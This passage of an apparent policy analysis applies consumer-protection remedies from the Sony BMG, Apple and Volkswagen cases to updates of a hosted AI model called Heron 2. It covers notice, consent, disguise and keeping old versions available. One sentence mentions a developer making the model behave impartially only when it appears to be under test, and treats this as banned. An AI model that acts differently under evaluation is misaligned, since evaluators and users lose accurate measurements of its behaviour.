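| Tell buyers on the package and on the screen | Describe the change in the app before it takes effect, and in the release notes | Yes, except that a hosted model has no package |
| Obtain assent through a clearly labelled button | Ask users to switch to the new version | Only for some changes |
| Do not disguise the software | Use accurate version names and state the real purpose | Yes |
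| Let buyers remove the software | Keep the previous version available, or let users turn the change off | Not literally |

The duty to tell users is the easiest to apply to AI models, and a developer can often do it more effectively than Sony BMG could. Sony BMG did not know who had bought its discs, so the FTC required it to keep buying advertisements linked to search terms for a year to reach people whose computers had the security flaws. An AI developer can show a message to everyone who logs in, but it has less direct contact with people who use Heron 2 through another company's app. The Apple judgment addressed a similar problem by requiring Apple to ensure that its own staff and authorised retailers understood the battery information and passed it on. A developer could put the same requirement in its contracts with businesses that build on its model.

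The ban on disguise also applies well to AI models. It would cover presenting a substitute as the model the user selected, releasing a new version under an old version's number, and giving a false reason for an update in a release note. Volkswagen's description of its 2014 update would be an example of the last. The ban would also bar the developer from making Heron 2 behave impartially only when it appeared to be under test.

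The requirement to get users' consent applies less well to AI models, because asking before every update would be impractical and would teach people to click without reading. Consent makes most sense for changes that work against users' interests or share their information in a new way. Requiring it for a safety filter could defeat the filter's purpose, since the people most likely to refuse include those it is meant to stop. The developer would still have to tell users about the filter, but would not need their permission.

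The duty to allow removal must be adapted for hosted models, because users have nothing to delete and cannot restore the old weights on the developer's servers. A reasonable substitute is to keep the previous version available for six months. Running many old versions indefinitely would be expensive, and a developer may need to withdraw one quickly if it turns out to be dangerous. People who have downloaded the weights can keep the old file and decline the new one.
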